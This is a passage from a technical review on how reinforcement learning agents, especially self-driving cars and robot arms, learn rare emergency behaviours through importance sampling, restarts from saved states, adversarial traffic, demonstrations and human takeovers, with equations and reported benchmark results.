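The larger test was a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Each link failed about once in four years, and undelivered traffic brought heavy penalties. The policy joined the cities with the fewest possible links and added capacity to any link that was 90% full. The algorithm settled on a sampling rate at which each link failed about every 54 days. Its value estimate converged quickly, while the estimate from ordinary TD learning fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same figure.

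In this network, any single failure cuts some cities off from the others. The algorithm only evaluates a fixed policy, so it measured how harmful this weakness is but did not search for a better design. None of these experiments shows an agent learning a rare behaviour.

Two other assumptions limit the method. The first is that the designers know the true rate of the event, which is used to calculate every weight. If obstacles really appear in one episode in 500 and the designers assume one in 1,000, the estimated crash losses will be half of what they should be. The second is that the agent does not cause the event. This is true of gusts of wind, but not of many emergencies on the road. A car that follows too closely will have to brake hard more often, and one that takes bends too fast will skid more often. The rates of these events change with the policy, so no single rate is correct.

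### Improving the policy at the same time

Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, use importance sampling to train a policy. Their simulator has adjustable settings $\psi$, such as the wind or the friction of the ground, which nobody could control in the real world. After each simulated run $\tau$, the program makes two updates. It first improves the policy with a weighted policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim f_\psi}\!\left[\frac{p(\tau)}{f_\psi(\tau)} \sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, Q_\pi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

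Here $p(\tau)$ is the run's natural probability and $f_\psi(\tau)$ is its probability under the current settings. The program then adjusts $\psi$ to reduce the variance of this gradient estimate. Conditions that cause large gradients become more frequent, so nobody has to specify in advance which conditions matter.

Rare disasters also make it hard to choose a learning rate, because parameters that matter only in a disaster receive far larger gradients than the rest. Ciosek and Whiteson therefore scale the step separately for each parameter.

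One test of OFFER used a modified Mountain Car task. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted to the right, which changed when the car had to push forwards or backwards, and all penalties were 1,000 times as large. In one version, the car could tell which landscape it was in. Ordinary policy-gradient training improved its driving on the normal landscape but barely reduced the average penalty. OFFER learned to sample the shifted landscape about 80% of the time and cut the penalty there substantially, but it improved more slowly on the normal landscape.

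In another version, the car could not tell the landscapes apart and had to learn one policy for both. OFFER raised the rare landscape's share to about 90%, and the car soon caught up on the normal landscape because much of what it had learned applied to both.

These sampling rates are close to what Frank and colleagues' rule would give. If penalties in the two landscapes are otherwise equal, an event with a 1% probability and penalties 1,000 times as large accounts for about 91% of the expected penalty.

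The same method taught a simulated robot arm to reach a target without hitting a wall that was occasionally close by, which the ordinary method failed to do. All results are averages over 48 runs. For the first two Mountain Car versions, the study also reports results from the rare episodes separately, and these are good evidence that the rare response itself improved. However, these tasks are easy compared with road safety, because an event that happens once in 100 episodes still gives the program enough chances to learn that it matters. An event that happens once in ten million would give it far fewer.

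### Restarting from difficult moments

A simulator can also save a situation and return to it, which helps with long sequences such as the eight hard-brake choices. Suppose a program saves the state after each correct choice and always restarts from the most advanced saved state. A random driver then needs about five attempts for each correct choice, so it completes the whole stop after about 40 attempts instead of 390,000. This success gives the agent its first evidence that hard braking leads to a safe stop, though it still has to learn to brake this way reliably.

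*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduces RARE, a method based on restarting from saved states. During training, RARE saves states that look unfamiliar and states whose estimated value fits poorly with the value of the next state. Every 10,000 episodes, it pauses training, runs the current policy repeatedly from each saved state, and measures how often the policy succeeds.

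The program then estimates the regret of each state, the gap between how well the policy does there and how well it could do. The best possible result is unknown, so the program uses the best result measured so far from similar states. In one version of RARE, later episodes start more often from states with high regret. In another, the program replays transitions from such episodes more often. Both versions reserve part of the training for the task's original starting points, so that the agent does not forget how to handle them.

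Regret is a better guide to which situations to practise than the failure rate alone. Some situations are so bad that even the best driver would often crash, so practising them repeatedly would waste time. In a separate experiment, Gros and colleagues built a map with a narrow passage where even the best policy could reach the goal only some of the time. A version of RARE that used only failure rates spent too much of its training there and performed worse over the whole map.

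The main tests used Racetrack, in which a car with momentum must cross a grid without hitting a wall, and its attempts to accelerate sometimes fail. On one map, an agent trained by deep Q-learning reached the goal with probability 0.50. Go-Explore, an earlier method that restarts from the least-visited states, reached 0.65, and RARE reached 0.74. On the easiest map, RARE did no better than ordinary deep Q-learning. In a second task, with moving obstacles and a door, deep Q-learning never found the goal, while Go-Explore and RARE both did.

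The averages leave out training runs in which the agent never reached the goal, so they overstate how reliable the methods are. A success rate of 0.74 is also far from safe. RARE improved performance in states the agent found difficult, but the study did not separately measure whether the agent had learned a specific emergency response.

### Traffic that finds the car's weaknesses

Researchers working on self-driving cars have also trained an opponent to create difficult situations. The opponent can keep finding new ones, which helps because a fixed set of staged dangers becomes less useful as the car learns to handle them.

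*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, a method that starts from recorded traffic scenes in the simulator MetaDrive. A generator proposes several paths for another vehicle, and ADV-0 estimates how much reward the car being trained would earn against each. It usually picks one of the most damaging paths, but sometimes a less damaging one, and trains the car against it. It also trains the generator to prefer damaging paths, with a penalty for straying too far from natural driving. When the researchers made ADV-0 always pick the most damaging path, the car learned less well, probably because those paths were too difficult for it early in training.

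Cars were trained with six reinforcement learning algorithms and tested in five kinds of traffic. On average, those trained with ADV-0 crashed in 24.0% of scenes, compared with 32.0% for those trained only on recorded traffic. The improvement extended beyond the kind of attacks they had practised to ordinary recorded traffic, where the crash rate fell from 20.9% to 15.9%. The cars also completed more of their routes there, so they had not simply learned to hold back. However, a 15.9% crash rate is still far too high for driving on real roads.

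Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, trained a car to turn left across oncoming vehicles while an opponent disturbed the car's sensor readings instead of the traffic. The opponent could alter the readings at no more than five of the 30 steps in an episode, so it learned to save its attacks for critical moments. To keep the disturbed steps from being too rare in training, the researchers drew half of each batch from a separate buffer of disturbed transitions.

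| Size of disturbance | Collisions, Wei and colleagues | Collisions, best other method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 3.67% | 31.83% |
| 0.05 | 4.40% | 50.50% |
| 0.07 | 38.67% | 61.33% |

The car was safer but slower. Without disturbances, it averaged 11.0 metres per second, compared with 13.0 for a standard method that also had no collisions. Some of the safety may therefore come from driving more slowly rather than reacting better at the critical moment. The car had also trained against the same type of opponent that attacked it in the test, which gave it an advantage over the other methods.

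Neither study reweights its difficult cases to match how often they occur on real roads. The cars therefore learn to do well in traffic more hostile than real traffic, and some loss of speed is to be expected.

Near misses are another source of difficult cases. In simulated testing they occur about a thousand times as often as crashes, according to the University of Michigan's *Self-driving cars* (2026), a press release on work led by Henry Liu. Training on both crashes and near misses improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at the university's Mcity test track. Liu points out that the vehicle avoided a crash in each near miss, so these records contain manoeuvres that worked. But the release gives no collision counts and does not define "safety performance", so the 90% is hard to compare with the results above.

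### How many trials does a test need?

Suppose a car meets $n$ obstacles and stops safely every time. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the car fails for fewer than 1% of obstacles, testers need about 300 encounters without a crash. Encountering that many obstacles naturally takes about 300,000 episodes, or nearly a year of continuous driving. Staging an obstacle in every episode reduces this to 300 episodes, or a little over eight hours.

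A car is likely to pass such a test only if it is much better than the limit. A car that fails for 1% of obstacles has only a 5% chance of passing 300 without a crash, while a car that fails for 0.1% has a 74% chance. If one crash occurs, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the testers need about 470 encounters to show the same thing.

The trials also have to vary as real obstacles do. If a car always reacts the same way to the same situation, 300 trials with one obstacle at one distance count as only one trial. The count starts again after retraining. In the University of Michigan release, Liu describes a "seesaw problem" in which engineers train a system to fix one fault, and later another side of that fault or a completely new one appears.

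Measuring rare harms on real roads takes a very large amount of driving. The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* cites a Bloomberg article on the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had then driven 20 million miles. They would have needed another 25 times that distance to show, even roughly, that they cause fewer deaths than bus drivers. Even if a fleet drove 300 million miles without a particular kind of accident, the $3/n$ rule would only show that such accidents happen less often than about once per 100 million miles. This record would also not be evidence for reinforcement learning, because it would measure the safety of a complete system rather than the effect of any one training method.

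Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials needed to measure how often a system fails. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the environment's random events as an opponent's moves. The method learns the chance of failure from each state, much like a safety critic, and uses it to make dangerous events more likely. It then reweights the results to correct for this change. In a small grid world, a trained agent failed about four times in 1,000 attempts. Plain repetition needed 19,306 episodes to settle on that figure, and the new method needed 552. The new method's episodes were about four times as long, so it reduced simulated steps by a factor of roughly nine, compared with 35 for episodes.

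### Dense deep reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues applied the idea to whole traffic scenes in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). Their method trains the surrounding vehicles that test a car, while the car's own driving system stays unchanged.

The vehicles around the car being tested normally move as they do in recorded human traffic. Every tenth of a second, a simple measure of danger identifies the vehicle best placed to cause a crash and the manoeuvre most likely to do it, such as cutting in. A neural network sets only the probability that the vehicle carries out that manoeuvre. It is trained to make the estimate of the tested car's crash rate as precise as possible.

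Critical moments are also rare in the network's training data, because at most moments no nearby vehicle could cause a crash whatever it did. Feng and colleagues remove those uneventful moments and join the rest. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle moved into the car's path. The method deletes the 28 uneventful steps in between, so the outcome of the second manoeuvre passes directly back to the first. A later paper, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), also starts its training runs in critical states.

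Removing a state does not change the average gradient as long as no action there affects the outcome. In such a state every action has the same value $V(s)$, so its expected contribution is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,V(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) = V(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. What the state does contribute is noise. In practice the researchers use an approximate measure of danger, so the argument holds only if that measure does not discard any state in which the choice matters.

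In a first experiment, the network controlled eight vehicles and received a reward for making the car crash. The method removed 99.3% of all steps from the training data. After training, the vehicles caused many more crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data learned nothing useful.

The crash rate that comes out of the hostile traffic is far too high, so each crash needs a weight. If $P$ is the natural probability of the other vehicles' manoeuvres $u_k$ and $q$ is their probability in the test, the weight of a run is

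$$W = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

For example, if a driver would naturally cut in once in 10,000 similar situations and the test vehicle does so once in ten, a resulting crash is weighted as about a thousandth of a crash. The weighted average is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repeated tests, provided that every manoeuvre that could lead to a crash has some chance of occurring in the test.

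A weight that is the product of many ratios can become unstable. If 100 ratios are all 1.1, the weight is almost 14,000, and if they are all 0.9, it is about 0.00003. The method limits this problem by changing one vehicle's behaviour at selected moments and leaving everything else natural.

In the simplest driving test, the car crashed in about 3 in 1,000 runs in the hostile traffic and about 1.6 in 10 million in simulated natural traffic. After weighting, the two estimates agreed, as did the breakdowns by type and severity of crash. The table below shows how many test runs each approach needed for an estimate with a 30% margin of error.

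| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Mcity urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the two track tests, a real car drove among virtual vehicles. The often-quoted 100,000-fold speed-up comes from these tests, which used simplified models of human driving because even 10,000 laps would have been a great effort for a university group. A factor of about 1,000 to 2,000 better reflects what the method achieved with detailed traffic. The comparison also leaves out the computing time for training the traffic.

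### Can staged danger stand in for real danger?

A simulator may misrepresent how dangerous real traffic is. Feng and colleagues compare their estimate with simulated natural traffic, so "unbiased" means that the two simulations agree. If the simulated drivers brake later or cut in less often than real ones, both estimates will be wrong by the same amount.

One way to test a simulator is to compare it with accident records. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes simulated traffic for a real roundabout. The simulated vehicles crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in reality, and the types and severity of the crashes resembled those in police reports from 2016 to 2020. This is strong evidence that simulated traffic can reproduce known dangers, at least at a place with several years of records.

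Another approach is to train on generated dangerous situations and test on real ones. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* tested cars on recorded scenes that had been kept out of training and involved very short times to collision, abrupt manoeuvres or unusual paths. When the other vehicles could react to the car, cars trained with the paper's method, ADV-0, had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 90% for cars trained on recorded traffic. Some of what they learned from artificial attacks therefore carried over to real dangers, although the test was in a simulator.

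The same study's mathematical guarantee is much weaker support. It bounds how much worse a car can do in real traffic than in the generated traffic, and the bound grows with the difference between generated and natural driving. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a modest difference of 0.01, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the permitted loss is 14 times the largest possible value, so the guarantee rules out nothing. It also assumes that real traffic stays close to the natural driving model, which is the point in dispute.

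Dangers that nobody has imagined are the harder problem. OFFER and the method of Xu and colleagues can discover which conditions cause trouble, but only among those the simulator contains. Weighting cannot help either, because it applies only to events that occur in the simulation. Suppose the car passes 300 staged trials, but half of all real emergencies are of a kind that the simulator lacks. The trials show that the car fails in fewer than 1% of the emergencies in the simulator. If it fails in all the others, its overall failure rate could still be as high as 50.5%.

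Feng and colleagues vary the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. They suggest that others could add conditions such as weather, given enough data. Engineers can also take cases from real traffic. Sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit record how people drive, and the University of Michigan uses the recordings in its simulations. Such recordings can include dangers that no engineer thought of, but only those that have already occurred where there are sensors.

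## What do demonstrations supply, and what do they leave out?

A driver who stops for an obstacle shows the agent in one attempt a response that a random search would need to encounter about 390,000 obstacles to find. Demonstrations therefore help most when the right actions are hard to discover. They don't make obstacles more frequent, and they seldom show what follows a mistake. Most current methods for learning from demonstrations build on a few techniques published between 2017 and 2023.

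### Copying before practising

The simplest technique is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. If actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, training minimises the squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's over the set $D$ of demonstrations:

$$L_{BC}(\theta) = \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \lVert \pi_\theta(s) - a \rVert^2$$

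When the agent chooses from a fixed list of options, such as the car's five actions, training instead raises the probability of the recorded action. The agent then starts reinforcement learning from this policy rather than from random behaviour.

An agent pretrained with behaviour cloning can lose this head start very quickly. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, using 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. Their agent had an actor network that chose the actions and a critic network that estimated $Q$. The actor learned by shifting towards actions whose estimated $Q$ was high. Behaviour cloning had trained only the actor, so the untrained critic pushed it in arbitrary directions and wiped out the copied skill in the first round of training. The final agent stacked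 two blocks in 65% of attempts and three blocks in 1%, no better than behaviour cloning alone.

In *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* (2020), Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues avoided this drop by training both networks on the demonstrations first and keeping the imitation loss throughout later practice.

### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, loaded the demonstrations into the replay buffer before training and never let new experience overwrite them. Their program draws transition $i$ with probability

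$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = \delta_i^2 + \lambda\,|\nabla_a Q(s_i,a_i)|^2 + \epsilon + \epsilon_D$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the transition's latest TD error, and the second term measures how strongly the critic would push the actor to change its action. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives every transition some chance of being selected, and only demonstrations receive the bonus $\epsilon_D$. Importance sampling then corrects for the extra draws.

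The method also uses $n$-step returns, which add up $n$ observed rewards and an estimate of the value that follows. For the braking car, an eight-step return would carry the outcome of a stop back to the first hard brake in a single update.

In simulation, an agent learned to push a flexible clip into its housing from one demonstration, although only the demonstration's final transition earned a reward. It also learned the task on a real arm. The behaviour was hard to discover, but every episode required it, so it was not a rarely needed behaviour.

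### A margin for the expert's action

A recording of a driver braking hard doesn't show what would have happened if the driver had taken any of the other four actions. The network may overestimate the value of one of them, and because Q-learning uses the highest estimated value in its updates, the error will then spread to earlier states.

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, added a loss that keeps the expert's action $a_E$ ahead of the rest:

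$$J_E(Q) = \max_a\,[\,Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\,] - Q(s,a_E)$$

The margin $l(a_E,a)$ is 0 for the expert's action and 0.8 for all others, so the loss is zero only when the network values the expert's action at least 0.8 above every other action. Suppose an obstacle appears and the expert brakes hard, but the network values holding speed at 1.0 and braking hard at 0.5. The loss is then $(1.0 + 0.8) - 0.5 = 1.3$, and training raises the value of braking hard relative to holding speed until it is at least 0.8 higher.

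The algorithm, DQfD, adds this margin loss to one-step and $n$-step TD losses and a penalty on large network weights. It first trains on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates. Once it starts to play, it applies the margin loss only to the demonstrations.

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, with three to twelve recordings of human play for each. In the first million steps, it scored higher than a similar learner without demonstrations in 41 of the games. The other learner needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat the best human recording in 14 games. In the hardest games, DQfD drew demonstrations increasingly often during training, which suggests that they remained useful long after the initial copying.

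The margin is useful for emergencies because it lowers the value the agent assigns to not braking, even before the agent has hit anything. But it applies equally to every recorded choice. On an empty road, where coasting is nearly as good as holding speed, it still requires the value of whichever action the driver chose to exceed the other's by at least 0.8.

### Imitating only where the critic agrees

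Nair and colleagues wanted their robot to improve on imperfect demonstrations, so they applied the imitation loss only where the critic rated the expert's action above the actor's own:

$$L_{BC} = \sum_i \lVert \pi_\theta(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2 \;\mathbb{1}\big[\,Q(s_i,a_i) > Q(s_i,\pi_\theta(s_i))\,\big]$$

They added this to the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. In a second version, some training episodes also started from states in the demonstrations, much like the restarts from saved states in RARE. The table gives each method's best success rate, taking the median over repeated runs.

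| Task | Filtered imitation | With restarts | Behaviour cloning alone | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks, reward only for the full stack | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 blocks, reward only for the full stack | 1% | 54% | not tested | not tested |
| 4 blocks, reward for each block | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 blocks, reward for each block | 4% | 32% | not tested | not tested |

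The gaps for three blocks are too large to be due to chance. The results for four blocks come from two runs per method, and the results for six blocks come from one.

When the researchers removed the imitation loss but left the demonstrations in the replay buffer, the four-block agent learned to add one block and then pause. Adding another could have toppled the tower and lost the reward it already had. The agent was overcautious in the same way as the car that drives slowly everywhere, and the examples of success in the buffer were not enough to prevent this.

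The filter relies on the critic, so it can fail in emergencies. A critic that has learned to rate hard braking low on empty roads may also rate it low when there is an obstacle. It will then rate holding speed higher than braking, and the filter will discard the recorded stop where the agent most needs it. Designers who trust their staged stops could exempt them from the filter.

### Half of every batch

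An agent can also do without both the initial copying and the imitation loss if it sees the demonstrations often enough. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, introduced RLPD, which repeats these steps:

1. Act in the environment and store the transition in the agent's own replay buffer.
2. Draw half of a batch from that buffer and half from a separate buffer of earlier data, such as demonstrations.
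3. For each transition, compute the target $y = r + \gamma \min_{i \in Z} Q_i(s',a')$, where the current policy chooses $a'$ and $Z$ is one or two critics picked at random from a group, by default of ten.
4. Move all the critics towards $y$, and repeat from step 2 several times before updating the actor and acting again.

The critics also use layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. This guarantees that $|Q(s,a)| \le \lVert w \rVert$, where $w$ is the weights of the last layer, so the critics cannot assign an arbitrarily large value to an action missing from the data.

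In one test, RLPD had only 22 human demonstrations to help it learn to spin a pen, open a door and move a ball with a simulated robot hand. It beat the best earlier results, which used the full set of 500 recordings. Without layer normalisation, RLPD made no progress on any of the three tasks. The exact share of earlier data mattered little, though an equal split between earlier and new data gave the best compromise between speed and stability.

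For the braking car, engineers could record a skilled driver in staged clips of 100 steps, eight of them critical. Half of a batch of 256 then contains

$$128 \times 0.08 \approx 10$$

critical transitions, compared with 0.002 under uniform sampling of ordinary driving, and each of them shows the correct action. The staging is essential. If the driver had recorded ordinary trips instead, that half of the batch would contain about 0.001 critical transitions. Frequent draws do not add variety either. Twenty clips hold 160 critical transitions, so each one returns about every 16 batches.

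Even with ten good stops per batch, the critic can learn the value of braking hard, but its estimate for holding speed still comes from roads where holding speed is rewarded. Layer normalisation limits the resulting error but doesn't correct it. The agent has to hit some obstacles itself to correct the estimate, so the engineers should also stage obstacles in its own practice, or add a margin loss.

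Equal sampling has since become common in robotics. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, is built on RLPD, and *SymmGrid* (2026) reports that its policies took 36 to 105 minutes on average to train. SERL's successor, HIL-SERL, also lets a person take control from the robot during training. Goecks and colleagues fixed the share of demonstrations at 25%, which beat prioritised sampling when rewards were sparse.

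*RL Token* (2026), from the company Physical Intelligence, starts from a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. A small actor and critic then refine those actions while keeping them close to the original model's. Within a few hours of practice, this made robots up to three times as fast at the hardest part of tasks such as plugging in an Ethernet cable. Their success is good evidence that demonstrations help an agent find difficult sequences. But these robots, too, need the skill in every attempt, so the result does not show that an agent will keep a response it rarely uses.

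### Experts seldom get into trouble

Critical states are as rare in ordinary recordings of skilled drivers as they are on the road, and perhaps rarer, because skilled drivers avoid them. For example, a recording of a driver who slows down before an icy bend does not show how to recover from a skid.

Recorded driving is mostly routine. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) confirms this, as does an analysis of about 20 million scenarios from the driving dataset nuPlan in *Large Language Model Enhanced Differentiable Trajectory Planning for IoT-Enabled Autonomous Driving* (2026). *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) points out that a recording also shows only one good path through a scene, not the similar paths that would have ended in a collision.

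Average accuracy barely drops when a policy fails to learn a rare behaviour. A policy that copies the expert perfectly on the open road but never brakes for an obstacle still matches the expert's actions about 99.9992% of the time.

*ReactBench-AD* (2026) tested for this kind of failure by inserting obstacles into real driving scenes and comparing each model's plan with and without them. Six recent driving models largely failed to brake hard or swerve. Brief extra training on edited scenes substantially improved one of them, ReCogDrive. The improvement extended to unfamiliar objects and fully real scenes, and the model's ordinary driving barely got worse. This suggests that the model lacked examples more than ability. However, the test covers only obstacles close ahead, and it scores a single plan instead of letting the car drive on and react.

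### How copying errors grow

A policy that copies imperfectly will sooner or later drift into states that no expert visited, where it is likely to make more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the standard bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy departs from the expert in a state the expert visits, let $T$ be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The total cost $J$ then satisfies

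$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. The square arises because there are $T$ opportunities for a first mistake, and each can spoil up to $T$ steps. For example, suppose the car departs from the expert once in 10,000 decisions and never finds its way back. In an episode of 1,000 decisions, it then spends about 48 of them off course on average, and the bound allows for a cost of up to 100.

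The extra cost grows at most linearly with $T$ if the policy is accurate in the states it reaches itself and an expert could repair its mistakes. It is then at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in those states and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. DAgger, an algorithm from the same paper, is designed to achieve this linear bound by collecting the expert's choice of action in states the learner has reached.

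On an open road $u$ is small, because a good driver can easily correct a slight drift. In the braking example, one wrong choice out of eight causes a crash that no expert can undo, so $u$ includes the full cost of the crash. The linear bound therefore gives a much weaker guarantee for the emergency than for drift.

More recent theory shows that the square is not inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse training that maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions. They assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and that the set $\Pi$ of candidate policies contains the expert's. If the policy also follows one rule at every step, its expected shortfall is at most of order

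$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the range of the total reward and $n$ the number of demonstrations. The length of the episode matters only if it increases $R$. Tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game agreed with this.

For the car, the number of demonstrations needed still depends on how rare obstacles are. A policy that never brakes loses only $0.001\,C$ per episode on average, where $C$ is the crash penalty. With $R$ roughly equal to $C$, the bound rules out such a policy only once $n$ exceeds about $1{,}000 \log|\Pi|$, ignoring constants. This requires demonstrations from thousands of ordinary trips, or from far fewer trips with staged obstacles.

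Imitation errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that settles down on its own after a disturbance. The proof uses two systems that cannot be distinguished from the demonstrations. A policy that copies the expert closely will destabilise one of them. This result applies to smooth policies with at most a simple kind of randomness. If the system itself may be unstable, as a spinning car plausibly is, no method that learns only from expert recordings can rule out exponential growth.

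Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states limit the growth of copying errors, which is a reason to record recoveries from staged skids as well as perfect laps. Action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at once, also helped in simulations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. A single chunk of eight hard brakes would give the car one chance to make a copying error instead of eight, but the car could not respond if the obstacle moved.

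### Learning from failed runs

Behaviour cloning cannot learn from failures because it would copy them, but a value function or a learned reward can. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) learns from failures in tasks with hidden traps, which are states from which the agent can never reach the goal. For example, a robot might push an object off the table. The environment gives no penalty for entering a trap, so the agent has to work out from its failures where the traps are.

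TW-CRL begins with successful demonstrations only and collects the failed runs from the agent's own attempts. It gives each state a label that depends on how late it occurred. At step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps, the label has size

$$w(t) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{e^{\alpha t}-1}{e^{\alpha T}-1}\right)^{t}$$

where the designer chooses $\alpha$. With $T = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, $w$ is 0.006 at step 20, 0.29 at step 50 and almost 1 at step 80. The label is positive in a successful run and negative in a failed one. A network $r_\phi$ learns to predict the labels by minimising

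$$L = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{successes}} (r_\phi(s_t) - w(t))^2 + \sum_{\text{failures}} (r_\phi(s_t) + w(t))^2\right]$$

where $N$ is the total number of states. The agent trains on this learned reward, makes new attempts, adds them to the data and repeats the process.

The researchers compared TW-CRL with six other methods, averaging the return over five runs. The two trap mazes came with 35 successful demonstrations each, and the robot tasks with ten.

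| Task | TW-CRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Trap maze, version 1 | 253.1 | 196.3 |
| Trap maze, version 2 | 201.3 | 113.9 |
| Robot pushes an object | −34.9 | −76.1 |
| Robot reaches a point | −6.0 | −6.0 |

In the first maze, TW-CRL also found a shortcut that none of the demonstrations showed. Leaving out either the failed or the successful demonstrations slowed learning and somewhat lowered the final return, and the effect was clearer in the second maze.

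The large gains in the trap mazes suggest that the agent learned to avoid traps, but the main results report returns, not how often it fell into one. The labelling also relies on the assumption that the decisive states come late in a run. This assumption fits a crash within eight decisions of an obstacle better than one that began with a poor choice a minute earlier. And the agent has to fail repeatedly to learn, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

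In *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026), adding 8,000 failed attempts at an object-pushing task lowered the success rate of behaviour cloning, which copies demonstrations, from 15.1% to 13.6%. With the same data, the average success rate of a policy trained by reinforcement learning inside a learned model of the task rose from 17.3% to 18.5%, though this gain is smaller than the spread between runs. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses failures only to inform the value estimates, while the policy imitates only successes. The paper reports safer navigation with strong task performance.

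### Practice after imitation

Reinforcement learning can also repair a driving policy that has already learned by imitation. Sheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExploreVLA*, first trained a model to copy recorded drivers and to predict upcoming camera and depth images. They then applied GRPO, which compares several planned paths for the same scene. Each path $\tau_i$ received the reward

$$R_i = \begin{cases} \text{PDMS}_i + \lambda b_i & \text{if } \text{PDMS}_i > \delta \\ \text{PDMS}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

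PDMS is a driving score from 0 to 1 that combines safety, progress and comfort. The bonus $b_i$ is higher when the model is less certain what the road will look like along a path, which indicates that the path differs from those in the recordings. Paths with a PDMS below the threshold $\delta$ get no bonus, so the model isn't given extra reward for an unfamiliar path that leads to a crash.

The table shows scores out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded traffic.

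| Measure | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 88.50 | 90.36 |
| No at-fault collision | 98.74 | 98.81 |
| Stays in the drivable area | 96.25 | 97.88 |
| Time to collision | 95.67 | 96.66 |
| Progress | 82.27 | 83.53 |

Almost all of the gain came from training with the driving score as the reward, which alone raised the total to 90.19. The novelty bonus added 0.17 points. The car became noticeably better at staying in the drivable area, but its collision score barely changed.

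Sheng and colleagues also show three scenes in which the imitating model hit a vehicle, passed dangerously close to pedestrians or ran a stop sign, and the retrained model avoided the error. These scenes show that retraining can correct critical failures, but the researchers selected them, so we can't tell from them how often it does. About 99% of the paths the model sampled after imitation already scored above 0.6, which left few clear failures to learn from.

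The model also practised only on recorded scenes. It planned a path, received a score and moved on to another recording, so it never had to continue from a bad position it had put itself in. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that this gives it little opportunity to learn to recover from its own mistakes.

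## What can an agent learn from a person who takes control?

A takeover shows an agent when a person thought it necessary to act and what that person then did. Some methods copy the person's actions and ignore the timing. Others learn only from the timing, which is all an emergency stop provides, and a few use both.

### Copying the corrections

DAgger, the algorithm by Ross and colleagues that limits the growth of copying errors, works in rounds:

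1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive, but at each step carry out the expert's action instead with a certain probability.
3. Record the expert's choice of action in every state, including those where the car did something else.
4. Add these records to the earlier ones, retrain the policy on all of them, lower the expert's share of control and return to step 2.

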